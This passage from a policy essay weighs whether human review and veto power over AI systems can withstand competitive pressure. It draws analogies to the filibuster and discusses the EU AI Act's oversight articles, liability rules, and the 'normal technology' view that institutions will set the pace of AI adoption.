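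The filibuster restrains whichever party holds the majority, so neither party loses ground to the other by leaving it in place. A company's review process restrains only that company, so if a rival drops its own checks, the careful company falls further behind every day. A senator who is sure the other party will abolish the filibuster has less reason to preserve it. A company that expects its rivals to drop human review likewise has less reason to keep its own, and it would start losing business as soon as they did.

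Senators often defend the filibuster because they expect to need it when they are in the minority. Companies have less reason to keep human review as insurance, because they can bring it back at any time, as long as they still employ people who can do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. A company that restored the approval step after several years might find that nobody on its staff could judge the proposals.

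The public has a stronger reason to keep the veto, since a dangerous system might harm anyone and few people could protect themselves. But the public does not run AI companies. It is in a similar position to civilians in a war the Security Council fails to stop, who have the most at stake and no vote. People mostly have to act through governments to have any say over a company's checks.

### Whether law can protect it

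The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stop the system and to ignore or reverse its output. The design must also help them stay aware that they tend to trust the system too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

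The act mostly protects people's power to override or halt a system, and does not require them to approve every action. It has stricter rules for a few uses. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, for example, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirements on competence and over-reliance are important because without them, a reviewer who approves nearly everything could comply. Anthropic's experiment suggests that these requirements will be hard to meet in jobs that consist of clicking through requests.

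The act originally scheduled these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A delay is much less drastic than abolition, but the pressure to relax the timetable came before the duties had taken effect.

Because of the filibuster, supporters of a federal AI oversight law would need 60 votes to get it through the US Senate, and opponents would later need 60 to repeal it. The law would lose that protection if a majority abolished the filibuster. Agency rules would be easier to undo than a law, through the Congressional Review Act.

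Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Congress could then repeal its own law without ending stricter rules in California or New York. He also thinks that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. In the earlier example, a company drops full review if it bears a tenth of a $500,000 harm, but keeps full review if it bears the whole amount. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough, because the incentives are misaligned. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

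No national law binds foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will depend on international coordination. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he thinks completely halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. An agreement that no country could leave without the others' consent would amount to an entrenched veto, and for the same reason governments would be reluctant to accept it.

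### Why human control might last

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think how quickly people and organizations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than technical progress will. This view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate and highly autonomous species.

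Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. These trials act as a veto, and they have survived even though every year of delay keeps good drugs from people who need them. Kapoor and colleagues also mention resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They regret both, but both show that people can refuse a productive technology for a long time.

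The people who hold these vetoes mostly do not compete with those they restrain. A drug company that skipped its trials might be ready to sell before its rivals, but the regulator would not allow the sale, and the regulator does not go out of business for being slow. Competition between companies therefore puts much less direct pressure on a regulator's veto than on a company's own checks. It still adds indirect pressure because companies lobby governments and governments want their industries to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect growing AI profits to strengthen that lobbying.

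Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with results that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A programmer can run a test to see whether code works, but no such test exists for whether a research paper is worth publishing. In their group's first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. When an AI system's work is often bad and only an expert can tell, people lose very little by requiring human review. If half the proposals in the earlier example gained $100 and the other half lost $100, carrying them all out would earn nothing, even before counting any serious harm.

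This argument holds only as long as the performance gap lasts, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as the agents improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If agents become reliable at open-ended work, human review will become more expensive for that work too.

The February study of Claude Code partly supports the claim that people set the pace. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and Anthropic concluded that users were giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. Users' habits were evidently limiting its use, though they were changing fast.

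Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They ask, for example, whether computer simulations could make drug testing faster. Such reform could help a veto survive by making it less burdensome. Budget reconciliation may have protected the filibuster in a similar way, but it also left the minority with less to block. People who hand routine decisions to AI could likewise find that more and more decisions count as routine.

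The two accounts differ on where human review will disappear. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, companies that keep it should eventually lose business to companies that drop it, whatever the field. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, review should fade quickly in work such as programming, where tests can confirm a result, and much more slowly in medicine, law and research. The experience with coding agents fits both accounts, so it cannot show which is right.
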